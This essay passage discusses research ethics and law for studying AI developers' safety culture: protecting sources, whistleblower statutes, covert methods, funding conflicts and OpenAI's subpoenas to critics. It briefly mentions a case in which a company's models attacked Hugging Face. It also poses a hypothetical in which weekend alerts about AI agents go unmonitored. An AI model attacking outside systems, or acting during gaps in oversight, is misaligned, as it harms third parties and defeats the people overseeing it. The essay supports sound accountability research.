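Checking a document can also expose its source. In 2017, reporters at The Intercept showed the US government a copy of a leaked intelligence report to verify it. Investigators found that six people had printed the report and that only one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the outlet from a work computer. She went to prison. A researcher who wants a company to confirm a leaked memo should describe its contents and keep the copy private. Even quoting distinctive phrases is risky if a security team can search staff messages for them, as OpenAI's reportedly can.

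Some precautions take little effort. Sources should use their own phones and computers, off the office network. Researchers can store contact details separately from interview notes, link the two with a code, and delete the code once they have checked the quotations. Waiting a few months before publishing makes it harder for a manager to identify a source by checking calendars. But findings about a fast-growing company go out of date, so it may be better to publish the finding promptly and hold back the quotation.

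Checking quotations with sources is worthwhile because they know which phrases their colleagues would recognise. Some will also want to soften criticism they now regret. Researchers should remove anything that identifies the speaker, correct mistakes, and report how many quotations changed. They may also disguise a source by altering an irrelevant detail, as long as they tell readers they do this. They should never present one source as two, because readers would count one account as two independent ones.

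### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to particular recipients, and an academic with a notebook is rarely one of them.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Suspected breaches of any law, including SB 53 | Government bodies, managers, and colleagues who can investigate |
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, even if no law is broken | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues |
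| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and suppliers, among others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act from August 2026 | Internal channels and authorities; the public in limited cases |
| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI employees, plus contractors in one version | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to the public or national security | Recipients inside and outside the company |

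SB 53 does not list journalists or researchers among the recipients of protected disclosures (FindLaw, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, adds that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. The law also leaves out contractors, although developers often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. Under FindLaw's definition, a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who thought a model might help someone kill 40 people would have no protection under this part of the law unless the company had also broken a rule. It is also unclear which employees count as "responsible" for such risks. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the term could cover everyone who works on information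 security or only a few members of a safety team.

SB 53 helps employees who can use it. It bars developers from enforcing contracts that prevent protected reports. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. This would help when the two sides give different reasons for a dismissal. The law would probably not have helped Tomek Korbak if OpenAI fired him for talking to METR, because METR is a nonprofit and not a public authority.

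Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with directors every quarter. The law does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify that person. If only a dozen people are allowed to use the channel, they have the same problem as the three-person team.

California's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which SB 53's stricter rules begin, takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit is a more serious deterrent, because the employee could win damages and a court order against the retaliation.

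eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reported that the EU whistleblower directive's protection against retaliation would extend to reports of AI Act violations from 2 August 2026, though artificialintelligenceact.eu warned that some member states might be late. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. But AIWI explains that it covers people whose contracts fall under EU law, so an engineer in San Francisco would normally not be protected. That engineer could still use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which lets people with a professional connection to a developer report and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

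The United States still has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call the act the strongest proposal so far because it would cover dangers that aren't illegal. They say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned a government body before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The gap in protection they describe is real, though Koch founded AIWI, which campaigns for such laws.

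By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Neither Grassley's act nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December. By then Congress also had three broader AI bills before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three propose a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

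If a source has evidence of serious danger, researchers should therefore explain the official channels for reporting it before the interview starts. Legal protection for a report to the attorney general does not make it safe for the source to repeat the same facts to a researcher.

### Does a powerful company deserve protection?

Research ethics rules developed largely in response to abuses of patients, prisoners and other people who could not easily refuse. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can defend itself with lawyers and a press office, and it can't feel shame or fear. If researchers needed its consent, it could veto any study it disliked, and the companies with the most to hide would be studied least. The people a dangerous release would harm have not consented to that risk either.

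This is a good argument against asking a company's permission to study how it makes safety decisions, but it does not justify publishing whatever a researcher finds. Transformer notes that executives fear staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, and some of those secrets have nothing to do with safety culture. A competitor might pay a lot for a new training method, but readers don't need it to judge whether managers rushed a test. Details of how a company guards its models could also help someone steal them.

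Governments can reduce this conflict by offering a secure place to report. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, argue that an official hotline would reassure companies that their secrets were protected and whistleblowers that somebody would act on their information. Researchers who want to inform the public can't rely on a hotline, because what they report to it may never become public.

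Companies also deserve fair comparisons. Bullock and Arnold warn that a law protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strict ones. Researchers who look only for broken promises could create the same incentive. If one developer promises ten days of testing and does eight, while another promises nothing and does two, these researchers would criticise only the first, even though it tested for longer.

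A right of reply protects readers as well as the company. The researcher should send the company each factual claim, allow perhaps ten working days for an answer, and publish the substance of the reply. The company should not see the quotations or have a veto. If a claim is so specific that it would reveal who made it, the source should decide whether the researcher can send it. If the source refuses, the researcher may have to drop the claim, since publishing it would expose the source too.

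### Covert methods

People may behave differently when they know a researcher is watching. If a company refuses all access, a researcher who hides their purpose might see things that nobody else can. Whether that justifies the deception depends on who they deceive and what else they could have tried.

Taking a job in order to observe colleagues secretly is the hardest method to defend. The researcher would sign a confidentiality agreement while planning to break it, and colleagues would confide in someone they took for a friend. The method is harder still to defend in a safety job, where a researcher who noticed a dangerous fault would have to either report it, and so change the behaviour they came to observe, or stay quiet and let the model be released. Employees who take a job honestly and write about it later avoid these problems, though they may still breach their contracts.

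In 1992, two ABC reporters used false job histories to get work at the American supermarket chain Food Lion, where they secretly filmed how it handled food. A jury awarded the chain more than $5.5 million. An appeals court cut this to $2 in 1999, leaving only damages for trespass and disloyalty to an employer. The litigation lasted seven years, and few universities would pay to defend a case for that long.

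Secret recording is even worse. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors have accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven and unrelated to research, but a security team that has dealt with such a case will be quick to treat any hidden observer as a spy. In California, recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent is also a crime.

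Online channels vary in how private they are. A chat server that admits anyone and has 5,000 members resembles a public meeting, so a researcher could reasonably describe its general habits and ask permission before quoting anyone. An invitation-only group of 20 employees is more like a private gathering. A researcher should join it only after telling the members who they are, and should never use a borrowed login.

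Using leaked files is easier to justify because a researcher who only receives them has deceived nobody. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public matter, partly because he had not been involved in recording it. A researcher who asks an employee to copy files might not have this defence, and would be asking the employee to take a much greater risk. Even when files arrive unasked, it is right to leave out personal details about staff and technical secrets that don't bear on safety.

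### Money, jobs and loyalties

A funder can distort research even if every researcher is honest. Suppose ten teams estimate what share of a company's staff distrust its reporting channel. The true figure is 30%, but the teams use different methods, so their estimates are spread evenly from 21% to 39%. If the company renews funding for the five teams with the lowest estimates and a campaign group funds the other five, the company's teams will average 25% and the campaign group's 35%. A reader who sees only one group's work will be misled.

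Taking money from a company creates a conflict of interest when that company is also the subject of the research. The hope of a job there may be a bigger problem because it doesn't appear in a list of grants. Researchers could promise that, for two years after publication, they won't take a job or consulting work from any company they studied. That is a lot to ask of junior academics on short contracts, so they should at least disclose any applications to those companies and any offers from them.

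Access gives a company influence over researchers even if it pays them nothing. OpenAI refused to speak to Karen Hao for three years after her critical profile, and a researcher whose next project depends on the same company may hesitate to criticize it harshly. Researchers can reduce this influence by studying several companies and gathering outside evidence before entering any of them. If a company reviews a draft, it should have a deadline and be able to object only to factual errors and to details that would reveal secrets or weaken security. The researcher can keep every version and publish the number of changes.

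Campaign groups create the opposite pressure. A group that lobbies for whistleblower laws would find it awkward to publish evidence that staff already trust their company's reporting channels. It may also supply sources who share its views, which biases the sample. Campaign groups usually have less money than AI developers and can't offer researchers equity, but their influence can be harder to notice because the researcher often agrees with them.

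The same rules should apply to both kinds of funder. Researchers should publish the funding agreement, specify their questions and methods before they see the data, and keep the right to publish unwelcome results. If a company may only check a draft for errors, the same limit should apply to a campaign group. Researchers can test a funder by asking, before they take its money, what result would disappoint it and whether it would publish that result on its own website.

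### Legal pressure on outsiders

AIWI reports that it received its cease-and-desist letter during the campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Transformer adds that the campaign had asked the company's employees whether they supported internal channels. Koch said that AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch and was comfortable with its legal position. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. That may have been sensible, but outsiders can't read the letter or ask the company why it objected. His refusal also shows that campaigners, like academics, may keep quiet to protect a relationship.

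OpenAI's subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, are better documented. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company received them in 2025, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was Encode, a small policy group that had helped draft SB 53 and had opposed OpenAI's plans to become a for-profit company. In an account quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #15*, Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He withheld the details until the governor had signed SB 53, to avoid distracting from the bill.

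Calvin said OpenAI subpoenaed his communications about SB 53 with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees, and he called the subpoena intimidation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the group received a nearly identical demand for all its communications with journalists and former employees, among others. Both accounts appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

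OpenAI's Jason Kwon denied this. He said the subpoenas were part of the company's defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which Encode had sided with Musk, and that delivery by a sheriff's deputy was standard. In Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), he said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with the company's commercial competitors. He also published an excerpt that he said showed every document request. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary accusing the critics of avoiding questions about "who is really funding them".

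OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether a competitor was paying its critics, and researchers can make such questions unnecessary by publishing who funds them. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode, and Johnston said he would have happily answered the same question with "man I wish". But both men describe requests that went far beyond funding. A former employee who had spoken to one of these groups in confidence would have had good reason to worry, whatever OpenAI intended.

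Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected in public, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He warned that abuses of power come from many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges, which is close to Diane Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept damaged O-rings. His objection is also evidence about OpenAI's culture, since a senior employee felt able to criticise the company by name but thought he might be risking his career.

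Academics can receive subpoenas. In 2011, the US government demanded Boston College's recordings of interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, on behalf of police there. The interviewers had promised to keep the recordings secret until the speakers died, but courts made the college hand over some of them. Researchers should therefore promise confidentiality only as far as the law allows, and tell sources what that means. They can also set a schedule for deleting identifying details and follow it from the start, because deleting records after a subpoena arrives may be a crime.

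### When publishing could itself cause harm

Suppose a source reveals that nobody at a developer checks alerts about its AI agents on weekends. The public has good reason to know that the company neglected its monitoring, but publishing the days would also help an intruder choose when to act. In such cases, security researchers often tell the company privately and give it a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix the fault before they publish. A researcher studying safety culture who does the same can also report how quickly the company responded, which is useful evidence about its culture.

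Most findings about culture don't depend on dangerous details. A researcher can report that managers released a model with a known fault and leave out how to exploit it. They should say that they have left something out and why, so readers can allow for the gap. If the company does nothing and the danger is serious, the researcher can go to officials. SB 53 provides for members of the public, as well as companies, to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.

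A finding that looks harmless can hurt sources if it prompts a search for whoever spoke to the researchers. A reassuring finding can also do harm if a company quotes it in marketing long after the staff whose work justified it have left. Researchers can't entirely prevent such misuse, but they can state in the first paragraph when they did the fieldwork and which teams they studied.

These risks can also become an excuse for never publishing. A company can nearly always describe some harm that criticism might cause, so it should have to identify the sentence that causes the problem. The researcher can then change that sentence and still publish the finding.

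### When is it better to refuse access?

Researchers should rarely refuse access, because refusing usually means giving up evidence that outsiders can't get any other way. One good reason to refuse is a contract that lets the company remove a finding and forbids the researcher to mention the removal. The researcher's name would then make a misleading study more convincing. Another is an offer to interview only people the company selects, on the condition that the researcher approaches no one else. A study on those terms could easily be less informative than a dozen conversations with former staff.

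An access agreement can also restrict what a researcher may do with evidence they already have. Suppose a former employee describes a rushed test, and the company's files later confirm it. The researcher may be unable to publish the confirmation, and the company might argue that the original story also came from its files. Leaving dated notes with a lawyer before signing the agreement would help settle such a dispute.

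The usual argument for accepting bad terms is that a less careful researcher would otherwise accept them. Some staff at AI developers give the same reason for staying in jobs that trouble them. The argument has some force in both cases, but it could justify almost any terms. Researchers should decide which conditions are unacceptable before negotiations begin, and ask to read the contract before agreeing to keep it secret. That way, if the terms are bad enough to refuse, they can publish them.
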